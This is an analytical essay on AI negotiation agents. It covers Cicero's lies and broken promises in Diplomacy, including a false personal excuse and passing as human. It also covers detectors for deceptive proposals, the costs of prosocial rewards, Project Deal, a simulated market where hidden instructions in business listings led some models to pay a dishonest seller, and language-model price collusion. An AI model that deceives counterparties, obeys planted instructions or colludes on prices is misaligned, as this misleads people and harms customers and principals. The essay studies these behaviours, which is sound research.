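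The North Sea promise is the hardest to defend. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed plans after reassuring England, because it had already made the plan with Germany. The order of events is strong evidence for this but not conclusive, because Cicero recalculated its plan after every message and could have switched from attacking England to defending it and back again.

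The way Meta ran the league games makes such a switch more plausible. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, so the developers used a separate machine for each conversation and another to update the orders. The machine that wrote to England could have been working from a plan that didn't yet reflect Germany's latest message. The message to England may also have been one of those that contradicted the plan but that the filter missed.

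A transcript shows only what Cicero wrote and did, so a record of the intent behind each message would be needed to show which explanation is right. Even on the most charitable explanation, Cicero let England go on believing a promise that Cicero no longer planned to keep.

The broken agreements with England and Russia look more like changes of plan. Both covered what Cicero would do over several turns, but its intents were reliable for only one turn. The two promises may have matched its plans at the time and afterwards affected its moves only through its small preference for what a person would do.

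When Russia asked Cicero why it had attacked, Cicero wrote that it had expected Russia to attack first. This reply is more revealing than the broken agreement. An intent contains only orders, so the language model had no record of a reason for the attack. The planner may have predicted an attack by Russia, but nothing tied the explanation to that prediction. Bakhtin and colleagues list explanations among the things that their intents couldn't control.

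The girlfriend excuse is plainly false, and no change of plan could explain it. People chat about their personal lives during games, and the developers knew that this led the language model to invent details about its own. They blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this, including "timezone" and "internet". Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem human, but they don't show that it did. The developers had also chosen not to tell players in advance that Cicero was an AI, partly to see whether it could pass as a person. The honesty rule covered only moves, so it did nothing about this larger deception.

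Four examples can't show how often Cicero misled people. Park and colleagues describe a clear pattern of broken commitments but don't count the commitments Cicero kept. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed twelve games in which human players had marked their own lies, and about 5% of the messages were lies. An estimated less than 1% of Cicero's messages contradicted its plan, though this leaves out promises that were sincere when made but later broken. Cicero may well have lied less than its opponents and still told some serious lies, so "largely honest" and the examples of deception can both be accurate.

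### Whether a sincere promise is enough

According to Park and colleagues, Meta's developers also said that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Taken literally, this is a claim about what Cicero planned when it wrote a message. Cicero's defenders can say that the rule was only a promise of sincerity. Diplomacy players have to react to new information, and a player who could never abandon a plan would be easy to exploit.

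That defence works against the accusation of lying, at least where the plan really did change, but it is much weaker evidence that the rule protected anyone. If Cicero makes England a promise and changes its plan a minute later, England is just as exposed as if the promise had been a lie from the start.

Like Skyrms's account of animal signals, Park and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't depend on intentions. It covers any system that regularly creates false beliefs in others as a means to some goal other than the truth. An agent that makes sincere promises and routinely breaks them could meet this definition. The definition is therefore a better standard for judging the effect on counterparties, but it doesn't help a developer find out what went wrong. If the agent misstates its current plan, the developer needs a better filter, whereas fixing broken promises requires a planner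 that gives more weight to what the agent has already said.

The same problem arises in ordinary trade. Suppose a seller's agent tells the buyer of the $100 item that it will hold the item until evening at $70, so the buyer lets another seller's offer of $75 expire. An hour later, the agent accepts $85 from someone else. This earns its principal an extra $15, but the buyer has lost a deal that would have been worth $25. The agent meant what it said, but the buyer lost as much as if the agent had lied about its plan.

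A duty to correct earlier statements would help in some of these cases. If the agent had to tell the buyer as soon as its plan changed, the buyer might still be able to accept the $75 offer. Cicero had no such duty, and the filter that protected its secrets would sometimes have blocked a correction. Goff told Vice that Cicero learned not to volunteer information but usually answered a direct question honestly. Honest answers help a player who already suspects something and knows what to ask.

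### Spotting a promise that is likely to fail

A counterparty might protect itself by checking each proposal before relying on it. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2025) built a detector for deceptive proposals using Cicero's estimates of how good each set of moves is for each player. They tested it mainly on lies that people told one another.

In the main example, Austria asks Italy to support the Austrian army in Serbia and says the army will stay there. The detector compares what would happen if Italy or Austria did something else. The values below are on a scale where the whole game is worth 1.

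- The bait is how much better off Italy would be if it helped and Austria kept its word, compared with Italy attacking Vienna instead. Here it is 0.054.
- The switch is how much Italy would lose if it helped and Austria used the opportunity to attack Trieste. Here it is 0.102.
- The edge is how much Austria, if it does attack Trieste, gains from having Italy's help instead of facing Italy's attack on Vienna. Here it is 0.011.

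A small classifier uses these three numbers and a representation of the message's wording to estimate the chance that the message is a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which were lies.

| Detector | Share of lies caught | Share of its warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Bait, switch and edge, with the wording | 24% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), asked directly | 55% | 10% |
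| Human players | 20% | 25% |

The detector issued only 20 warnings, and 19 were right. Llama flagged almost half of all messages, so a player would soon learn to ignore its warnings. On a larger collection of games that included Cicero's, the detector flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers agreed with 73% of those warnings. The published rates don't separate Cicero's messages from those of human players, so they don't show how often Cicero lied.

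The detector still missed 61 lies, three-quarters of the total. In 41 of them, the software found no explicit proposal to evaluate. When the researchers tested only messages that proposed specific moves, the share of lies caught rose to 41%. A false excuse like Cicero's phone call proposes no move, so the detector would have to judge it from the wording alone.

The switch value may be more useful to the recipient of a promise than a judgment about whether the promise is a lie, because it measures how much the recipient would lose if the promise failed for any reason. England could have used it to see how exposed it would be if Cicero didn't defend the North Sea, even if Cicero's promise was sincere. The buyer waiting for the $70 item could estimate the same kind of loss before letting the $75 offer expire.

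That requires a good estimate of the other side's position, which a buyer often has. The advantage also requires an estimate of what the other side would gain, which is harder to know in a real negotiation than in Diplomacy, where everyone can see the board. Wongkamjan and colleagues haven't yet tested whether warnings help people during live games.

### Making broken agreements expensive

If an agent loses more than it gains by breaking a promise, it has its own reason to keep its word. Kramár and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. Their agents made structured agreements about which moves each would make, rather than writing messages in ordinary language. Agents that could make these agreements beat agents that couldn't.

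The researchers then added agents that made agreements and broke them when it paid. These agents did better than the ones that always kept their agreements, which were easy to exploit. The researchers tried two defences. Some agents stopped making agreements with anyone who had broken one. Others went further and played to reduce the offender's chances for the rest of the game. The second defence greatly reduced the advantage of breaking agreements. Agents that could adapt to it learned to keep most of their agreements, breaking one mainly when the gain was large and the victim could do little in return.

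This is conditional cooperation applied to promises. It works in Diplomacy because players see everyone's orders at the end of each turn, so a broken agreement to support someone's army is obvious, unlike a false claim about a reservation price.

Punishment would probably have had less effect on Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues say that its planner considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and didn't model how a conversation might affect later relationships in the game. Its estimate of a position's value came from training without any dialogue. Cicero could respond after an angry ally turned against it, but when deciding whether to break a promise, it couldn't estimate the value of that particular ally's trust. Some of its betrayals may therefore have hurt Cicero too.

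Even a planner that accounted for lost trust would have little reason to keep a promise to a player who was nearly out of the game and couldn't retaliate. An honesty rule matters most to these weaker players, but Cicero's rule still allowed it to change its plans after making a promise.

### A test for current agents

Cicero's rule gave the other player fairly reliable information only about the move Cicero was planning when it wrote. That information is useful in a game where people lie in about one message in twenty. But the rule left Cicero free to stay silent, to choose the true statements that helped it most, to change its plan without telling anyone, and to say anything about matters other than moves.

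Nobody knows how much protection this amounts to, because Meta didn't run the same agent against people with and without the rule. A test with current language agents could fill the gap. The agents would trade in a simulated market where outside offers appear and expire, as the $75 offer did, and each would try to earn as much as possible for its principal. Researchers would train four versions of one model:

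1. The first has no honesty rule.
2. The second may make a promise only if it currently plans to keep it.
3. The third follows the same rule and must also tell the counterparty at once if its plan changes.
4. The fourth can't break a promise after making it, because the software enforces it.

Most language agents have no separate planner, so researchers would need another way to tell whether a promise was sincere. Cicero's developers defined a message's intent as the actions that would most likely follow if nobody said anything more. Researchers can apply this definition directly by copying a negotiation at the moment of the promise, ending the conversation in the copy, and making the agent act. They would repeat this perhaps 20 times. If the agent nearly always kept its word, the promise was sincere. They would then continue the original negotiation to see whether the agent still kept the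 promise.

To measure the harm, they would rerun each negotiation without the promise. If the buyer earns $25 without the promise and nothing with it, relying on the agent cost the buyer $25. The average difference under each rule would show how well that rule protects counterparties. If counterparties lost nearly as much under the second version as under the first, sincerity alone would be a weak safeguard. If the third version removed most of the loss, developers could protect counterparties and still let their agents change plans.

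This test should also include people playing for money, half of whom know which rule the agent follows. A buyer who hears that an agent is honest may stop looking for other offers. In that case, a rule that covers only the agent's current plan could leave the buyer worse off than no rule.

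## What does concern for the other side cost the principal?

In the example where a buyer must guess the seller's cost, a welfare weight of 0.5 lowers the buyer's expected gain by $2.78. That calculation assumes the seller behaves the same whatever the agent cares about. A real counterparty might notice the agent's concern and take advantage of it, or might become easier to deal with. Researchers have measured both effects, but mostly in games between small neural networks from 2017 to 2020 and rarely in negotiations with people.

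### When a concerned agent earns more

Concern for the other side may not lower the principal's reward if the main obstacle to a good outcome is caution. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this in simulated stag hunts, where cooperating is risky because the partner may not. In the simplest one, two players earn 2 points each if they hunt together, and a player that forages earns 1 point whatever the other does. When hunting alone scored very badly, pairs of selfish learners tended to settle for foraging. Making one player value both players' points equally helped pairs learn to hunt almost as much as making both do so. When a mixed pair learns to hunt, the prosocial player and its selfish partner earn the same.

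The benefit depended on how easily the partner could learn. In the game Harvest, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2 points. If one agent waited, the other easily learned to wait too. But one prosocial agent helped little in a stag hunt on a grid, where the stag chased whichever agent was nearer. This made an agent more likely to run into the stag before its partner had learned to join in, so even a prosocial agent learned to keep away.

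Larger groups were harder to influence. In a group of five, one prosocial agent could greatly improve the chances of cooperation if it was at the centre of a star-shaped network, but it had little effect when all five agents were connected to one another. In a joint project whose outcome depended on whoever made the least effort, the group coordinated poorly even when all five agents were prosocial.

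Most negotiations have two sides, so the two-player results are more relevant here. However, Peysakhovich and Lerer write that an agent does better by playing selfishly if its partner can't adapt enough to learn to cooperate. A counterparty that follows a fixed script would be such a partner.

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) studied bargaining over several kinds of item at once, which is closer to negotiating a contract with several terms. Two small neural networks divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had its own hidden value, from 0 to 10, for each kind of item. If they failed to agree in time, neither scored. Selfish agents were rewarded for their own points, while prosocial agents were rewarded for the sum of both sides' points.

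The researchers also varied how the agents could communicate. Some could exchange proposals, which bound the sender if the other side accepted. Others could send strings of symbols that initially had no meaning and were not binding. The table shows the two sides' combined score as a share of the highest possible.

| Communication | Selfish pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Free messages only | 75% | 99% |
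| Free messages and proposals | 87% | 92% |
| None | 77% | 95% |

The selfish agents never learned to use the free messages. They mostly repeated a single symbol and took turns taking everything. The prosocial agents gave the symbols meanings and used them to work out who valued what. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes a similar failure among selfish agents in a 2019 study. These results are weaker evidence about current language models, which can already use language before they are trained to bargain.

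Prosocial pairs beat selfish pairs by 24 percentage points with free messages and by 18 points with no communication, so communication explains only part of their advantage. Cao and colleagues point out that a crude strategy, such as letting one agent take everything it values, can produce a high combined score. That strategy could leave the other agent's principal with almost nothing. The paper reports only combined scores for the prosocial pairs, so it is unclear what each principal would have received.

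### A smaller share of each deal

One negotiation between two of Cao and colleagues' prosocial agents shows how a principal can lose points when its agent pursues a high combined score. The pool held four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The first agent valued each cherry at 7 points and the strawberry at 9. It first proposed to keep all the cherries and the strawberry, which would have given it 44 points and its partner 28. After a message from the partner, which valued the strawberry at 10, the first agent gave the strawberry up. This lowered its principal's score by 9 points and raised the combined score by 1.

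This case is extreme because a point for the partner counted as much as a point for the principal. The agent would have kept the strawberry at any welfare weight below 0.9.

Negotiations with people provide better evidence of how much the principal loses through concern for the other side. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023) compared agents trained on selfish and fair rewards as they negotiated with people over books, hats and balls. In completed deals, the selfish agents averaged 6.79 points out of 10 and the fair agents 6.28, a difference of about half a point. The published standard errors suggest the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.97 points. When failed talks also counted, the two groups' scores no longer differed significantly.

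The cost also depends on how the reward defines a fair outcome. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained agents to haggle over items from the classified-advertising site Craigslist and compared three rewards. One increased with a better price, another with more similar results for both sides, and the third with the number of messages. All three gave −1 if the talks failed.

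Their agents learned only broad moves, such as "propose $150", and a separate program turned these into sentences. Training had made earlier negotiators' language ungrammatical or repetitive, and this separation prevented that. It also lets a developer change how much the agent concedes without changing how it talks.

He et al. measured the seller's result against the listing price and the buyer's against a private target price, with the price halfway between the two scoring zero for both. The "fair" price therefore changes with the buyer's target. For each item, they used targets of 50%, 70% and 90% of the listing price.

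One of their items was a used television listed at $275. Craigslist data don't include the parties' limits, so *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) assumes that the buyer would pay up to the full listing price and the seller would accept as little as 70% of it, which is $192.50 for the television. The table shows what each side gains at the halfway price under these limits.

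| Buyer's target | "Fair" price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $137.50 | $206.25 | $68.75 | $13.75 |
| $192.50 | $233.75 | $41.25 | $41.25 |
| $247.50 | $261.25 | $13.75 | $68.75 |

For the same television and the same limits on both sides, a buyer who names the lowest target gains five times as much from a "fair" agent as one who names the highest. As with a welfare weight, a principal could avoid most of the cost by misreporting, in this case by naming a false target.

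The same reward can also make an agent turn down a bargain. Suppose the buyer's target is $192.50 and the seller offers the television for $200. The two sides' scores are about +0.82 and −0.82. If the agent loses a point for each point of difference between them, the deal scores −1.64. No deal scores −1, so the agent would do better to walk away, even though the buyer would have gained $75 from the deal.

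Some agents will even give things away and get nothing in return. In one game that Hughes and colleagues designed, one agent had all the apples and could press a button to send the uneaten ones to another agent. Selfish agents never pressed it, while agents with a guilt term in their reward pressed it significantly more often, though they could only lose apples by doing so. A developer might want that generosity, but a principal who pays for the agent should know about it.

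### Who does the work in a group

Some principals can lose a lot even when total gains are high. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 small networks, which played in groups of five. Each network had a target angle for social value orientation, from 0° (selfish) to 90° (purely altruistic). In the game HarvestPatch, apples stopped growing back if agents picked too many. In Cleanup, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean a river.

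The table shows each group's total reward and how equally its members shared it. An equality score of 1 means everyone earned the same, and 0 means one agent earned everything.

| Target angles | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
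| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations of pure altruists produced far more reward than the selfish ones, but a few agents collected most of it while the rest worked for them. With moderate concern (45°), total reward in HarvestPatch was only 13% higher than in selfish populations, and in Cleanup it stayed close to zero.

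McKee and colleagues conclude that a mixture of orientations helps, because the typical agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones. In HarvestPatch, the median rewards were 27.8 and 15.8. But the mixed and uniform populations also differed in their average angles. At the same average of 45°, they earned similar totals, given how much the totals varied between training runs. The researchers didn't train a uniform population at 75°, so the high rewards in mixed populations with that average may come from strong concern rather than from the mixture.

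In the mixed population examined most closely in each game, agents with higher target angles did more for the others. In Cleanup, they removed more pollution, and the others' rewards tended to be higher relative to their own. If each agent had represented a different company, the companies with the most considerate agents would have borne much of the burden of the group's success.

Mehta and Shah, who also used small networks, found a smaller cost in a game where two agents took turns choosing between a safe payoff and a lottery for both of them. With the guilt weight the researchers estimated from people, the agents chose the safe payoff 46% of the time, up from 10% without guilt. The average gap between the two agents' results fell from 2.55 to 1.55.

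The reported total for both agents also fell, from 22.7 to 18.4. That total seems to include the guilt penalties, which aren't losses to any principal. Adding the reported penalties back gives about 21.3, roughly 6% below 22.7. The researchers trained each version only once, so another run might give a different figure.

### Opponents that take advantage

The principal loses the most when its prosocial agent meets a selfish one. Cao and colleagues trained one selfish agent in a community of ten others, of which either one or five were prosocial. They tested the selfish agent against the prosocial members and compared its earnings with what it would have earned by taking every item it valued.

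When the agents could exchange only proposals and the selfish agent couldn't tell whom it was facing, it earned 76% to 88% of this maximum. When each opponent had an identifying label, the selfish agent learned which ones would give in and earned 95% to 100%.

The researchers don't report what the prosocial agents earned in these games. An agent that takes everything it values leaves its partner only the items it values at 0. With values drawn at random from 0 to 10, that is about one kind of item in eleven. A prosocial agent whose opponent gets 100% of what it values would therefore keep, on average, no more than about 9% of what it wanted.

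A reward that adds both sides' points counts the opponent's gain in full, so it gives the agent little reason to resist a greedy opponent. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained on summed points had this weakness. A small trained model also exploited GPT-OSS-120B, which had no prosocial training, so concern for the other side isn't the only cause of exploitation.

The result with name tags is a problem for companies that advertise considerate agents. Such a reputation may attract honest customers, but selfish ones also learn from it which agents to press for concessions. An agent could partly protect itself by refusing deals that give its principal too little, even when the combined gain is high.

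Hughes and colleagues tested a defence of this kind, based on envy. Their agents with a guilt term cooperated well in Cleanup, where two of a group of five regularly did the cleaning. But the researchers call these agents "quite exploitable", because cooperation held only if most of the group had the guilt term. In their Harvest game, which resembles HarvestPatch, a single agent with an envy term could keep the apples growing by fining greedy agents. Each fine took 1 point from that agent and 50 from the offender, so the group lost much of the benefit to fines. In negotiation, envy can likewise lose the principal a worthwhile deal.

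Instructions can also change how much a language model trusts the other side. Saponara and colleagues gave eight language models the social preferences of human participants and asked for their choices in a game with up to six moves. The first player can take 30 points and leave 10 for the second player, or pass. If it passes, the second player can take 60 and leave 20 for the first, or pass too. If both pass, the first player can take 90 and leave 30, and the amounts keep growing with each pass.

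If the first player passes on the first move, it loses 10 points if the other immediately takes the larger share. If the other also passes, the first player can gain 60 points by taking on its next turn. If we ignore later moves, even a selfish player should pass if it thinks the other has at least a one-in-seven chance of passing too. In this game, passing out of concern for the other therefore lowers the first player's expected score only if almost all other players would take.

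More prosocial profiles generally made the models pass for longer. But on the last move of one version, where passing would leave both players with nothing, they made the models slightly more likely to take the points, which helps both players. Saponara and colleagues compared these choices with human play, not with the points the models would have earned, so their results don't show how many points, if any, the models lost by being more prosocial.

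They also found that a model's answers to a standard questionnaire about social preferences didn't predict how it played without such instructions. GPT-5.4 appeared self-interested when they asked for its own choices and prosocial when they asked it to predict a participant's. A company that wants to know how much its agent gives away will therefore have to observe its negotiations.

### Information the other side can use

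A prosocial agent may also reveal things that a selfish agent would keep private. Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to guess each side's hidden values from the agents' messages and the list of items. Guessing without this information was right 20% of the time. For pairs of prosocial agents, the program correctly guessed 81% of the second agent's values but only 26% of the first agent's. The second agent had learned to describe what it wanted, and the first had learned to listen and propose a division.

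That works well between two agents with the same goal, but the same openness could be costly with a selfish listener. A selfish buyer who has to guess the seller's cost offers $50 for the $100 item, so a seller whose cost is $40 gains $10. If the seller's agent reveals that cost, the buyer offers $40 and the seller gains nothing.

Openness can still save a deal. A seller with a cost of $60 would refuse an offer of $50, but if it reveals its cost, a selfish buyer will offer $60. The buyer then gets all of the $40 the deal creates. If the buyer's agent aimed for an even split, it would offer $80 and the seller would gain $20. The seller therefore benefits from openness only if the buyer's agent also cares about the seller's result, or if the seller has some other way to claim a share.

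Leaked information probably doesn't explain the selfish agents' success in Cao and colleagues' community experiments. A meaningful language developed only in the community where the agent that trained with all the others was itself prosocial. The selfish agents did well against prosocial opponents without learning anything useful from their messages. This suggests that an agent can be easy to exploit even if it doesn't reveal private information.

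The two problems also have different remedies. A developer can train an agent to value the seller's gain and still forbid it to reveal its principal's budget. But in contracts with many terms, complete secrecy would prevent some useful trades.

### Deals saved and customers who return

An agent that takes a smaller share of each deal can make up for it by completing more deals. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, an agent with the fair reward earned 92.5% as much per completed deal as one with the selfish reward. If the fair agent closed 90% of its negotiations, the selfish agent would have to close about 83% to earn as much overall. A gap of seven percentage points is plausible, since the hardest bargainer in the 2017 experiments with people closed far fewer deals than the imitation agent.

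But an agent may not need concern for the other side in order to close more deals. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, the agent that produced the highest combined score for the two sides had a selfish reward and had practised against a selfish partner. Fewer people walked away from it, and those who made a deal earned more than those who made one with the other selfish agents. In one negotiation, the person valued only the one book and got it, along with a hat, for the full 10 points.

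If better practice partners can teach a selfish agent to compromise, that is a serious challenge to the argument for prosocial rewards. Concern for the other side would then explain only the improvement beyond what those partners produce. A fair test would compare a prosocial agent with the best selfish agent a developer can train, rather than one that drives customers away.

Concern for the other side could more clearly benefit the principal when there is repeat business. Suppose an item costs the seller $40 and is worth $100 to the buyer, who can get it for $55 by bargaining hard or for $70 by splitting the gains evenly. The buyer gains $45 or $30 per deal and buys again whenever the seller is willing to return. If half the sellers refuse to return after each hard bargain, the buyer averages two deals per seller and gains $90 in total. Splitting the gains earns at least as much only if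 it brings three or more deals on average, which means no more than a third of sellers can leave after each deal.

At other rates of return, too, the even split pays for itself only if a third fewer sellers leave. That may be realistic for a factory's regular supplier but not for someone selling a sofa. None of the experiments with prosocial rewards lets the other side decide whether to come back, so they can't show how often better treatment has this effect. Cao and colleagues' agents, for example, had no memory of earlier negotiations.

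### What nobody has measured in language agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language agent to bargain as a buyer or seller on a joint or weighted reward. Piche and colleagues came closest by training models to split coins, with the sum of both players' points as the reward, but neither player in that game could walk away.

*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains language models that start from different viewpoints to agree on answers to open-ended questions. Another model judges the result, and a failed negotiation gets no reward. The agreement rate rose from about 92% to 97% during training. But neither side had a price limit or a principal who could lose money, so the increase doesn't show what concern for the other side costs.

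*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) uses the Nash product to guide a model that proposes a division of the gains directly, without negotiating in words. Its designers argue that models trained on human negotiations copy people's habit of settling for deals that leave gains unused. If so, a prosocial reward might help both principals find those gains, but a selfish reward might too.

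Tabacof and Joglekar's contracts would be good for measuring how much the principal loses, because their program already contains the value of each term to both sides. Researchers could add the buyer's result to the agent's reward with a weight of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.9 and leave everything else unchanged. They would need several training runs at each weight, and they should make the version with a weight of 0 as good as they can at avoiding failed talks.

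Each trained seller would first negotiate with buyers that don't learn. The change in the seller's own result, counting failed talks, would show how much it loses by taking a smaller share, minus what it gains from any extra deals. The researchers would then train new buyers to earn as much as possible from each seller. If a seller that gave the buyer's welfare a weight of 0.25 lost much more to these buyers than a selfish seller did, the extra loss would be due to exploitation.

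They could measure the effect of leaks by repeating those negotiations with a filter that removes statements about the seller's priorities. If the seller's result improved, its openness had been hurting its principal. If the result got worse, the two sides had been using the information to find better trades.

The last part needs people who keep the money they earn and can choose which seller to visit again. It would also have to be larger than the experiment in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, where the half-point difference came from just over 500 completed negotiations and had a margin of error of almost half a point. Reducing that margin to 0.2 points would take about 2,700 completed negotiations. Some of the buyers should know how much weight the seller gives to their results, because an agent's concern might cost the principal little while buyers are unaware of it and much more once they find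 out.

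## Do markets protect the weaker side, and who pays when agents cooperate?

A person who can take their business elsewhere has some protection against a greedy agent. The view that an agent owes loyalty only to its principal relies on this protection, and on the other side having an agent of its own. In an experiment at Anthropic, everyone had an agent and many possible trading partners, but people with weaker agents still got worse prices.

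### An office market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market among 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude asked each employee what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Agents then traded on their behalf, with a budget of $100 each, and nobody could step in once trading started.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus copies was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

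Many items sold in more than one copy, so the researchers could compare prices for the same item. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so people with the weaker agent lost roughly an eighth of the price.

Competition among buyers can even favour the stronger agent. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid against each other. In another copy of the market, a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35.

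The employees with weaker agents mostly didn't notice, and someone who doesn't know they got a bad price has no reason to look for a better agent. Anthropic asked employees to rank their results from the four markets before revealing which was real. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Employees also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages could hide unfair deals, because a deal unfair to the buyer cancels out one unfair to the seller.

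People with a weaker model couldn't make up for it with tougher instructions. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave this instruction.

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered to trade cheap goods, and some wanted their agents to be nice. Anthropic also warns that the price differences may partly reflect Opus agents finding better opportunities. A market of strangers with more money at stake could produce larger differences, or give people more reason to check their agents' work.

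### What a weak agent can lose

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of using a weak agent when there is no competition. Nine models haggled in pairs over electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated.

The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared it with weaker ones in 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal.

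| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from list price | Average payment, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |

Zhu and colleagues describe the last row as the seller earning 14% less, but 14% is the fall in the price, and the seller's costs don't fall with it. Suppose an item has a list price of $100 and costs the seller $75. A 6.1% discount leaves a profit of $18.90, while a 17.4% discount leaves $7.60, which is 60% less. A weak seller's profit could therefore fall by much more than 14%. The average payment was over $1 million, so the last column mostly reflects the houses.

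Having an agent can also be worse than having none. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its principal's budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller, compared with the lowest rates for any model of 0.4% and 0.3%, respectively. The researchers deliberately included budgets below the seller's cost, where a sensible agent would refuse to deal.

Some buyers with generous budgets told the seller how much they had and then paid more than the list price. More generally, agents with larger budgets bargained less. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budget levels.

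These models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But the gap between the two sides may persist. Zhu and colleagues expect that some consumers will use small models on their own devices to deal with merchants that run large ones.

### More sellers, worse choices

In principle, a buyer with a weak agent could avoid a bad deal by comparing several sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market that Microsoft built. Agents for up to 100 customers searched for restaurants or contractors among 300 businesses, sent them messages and chose among their offers. Each customer needed particular items and features, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating, and gained nothing from an order that lacked even one of them.

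When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the best possible result for their customers. With a more realistic search, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 lowered customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

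Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. If one seller asks $85 for the $100 item and a rival offers it for $60 a minute later, an agent that takes the first offer costs its principal $25. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their prices or quality.

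Some businesses also tried to manipulate the agents by inventing awards and reviews, warning of food poisoning at competitors, or hiding instructions to the agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

The businesses and customers were synthetic, and the agents didn't learn from earlier purchases, so a dishonest business couldn't lose its reputation. But learning can also hurt buyers. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement between them, learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents.

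### When the two agents are competitors

A reward that counts the other side's gain could correct some of these imbalances. But if the two agents represent competing sellers, the same reward can hurt their customers.

Suppose two shops sell similar items that cost them $40 each. If one shop charges p and the other charges r, the first sells 100 − 2p + r items a week. A shop that raises its price loses some customers to its rival, and others stop buying altogether.

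The first shop's profit is

(p − 40)(100 − 2p + r)

If its agent counts only this profit, its best price p satisfies 180 − 4p + r = 0. The other shop faces the same problem, so both charge $60. Each sells 40 items and earns $800.

Now suppose each agent also gives its rival's profit a weight of α. Both shops then charge

p = (180 − 40α) / (3 − α)

| Weight on the rival's profit | Price | Profit per shop | Customers' total loss, compared with α = 0 |
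|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | $800 | – |
| 0.5 | $64 | $864 | $304 |
| 1 | $70 | $900 | $700 |

At α = 1, each agent maximises the shops' joint profit, as a cartel does. The shops sell 60 items instead of 80. Customers pay $10 more for each of the 60, which costs them $600. They also lose $100 on the 20 items they no longer buy, which were worth between $60 and $70 to them. In total, customers lose $700 and the shops gain $200, a net loss of $500.

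Two agents that each care only about their own principal could also sustain a cartel at $70 through conditional cooperation, if they expect to compete for a long time. A shop that cuts its price to $62.50 while its rival charges $70 earns $1,012.50 that week. But if the rival responds by charging $60 from then on, the shop earns $100 less in every later week than if both had stayed at $70.

### High prices without instructions to collude

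In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can find collusive pricing strategies without communicating, each learning only from its own profits. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that the programs settled on prices above the competitive level, punished a rival that cut its price, and then returned to the high price. Other researchers have since argued that some results of this kind arise because the programs try too few alternatives. The programs also needed long and costly training, which made them less practical for real businesses.

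Language models don't have that limitation. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language agents compete on price. They told each agent to maximise its long-term profit but didn't mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. Each agent received past prices and its own sales, but no information about how demand worked or whether its competitor was a computer program. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

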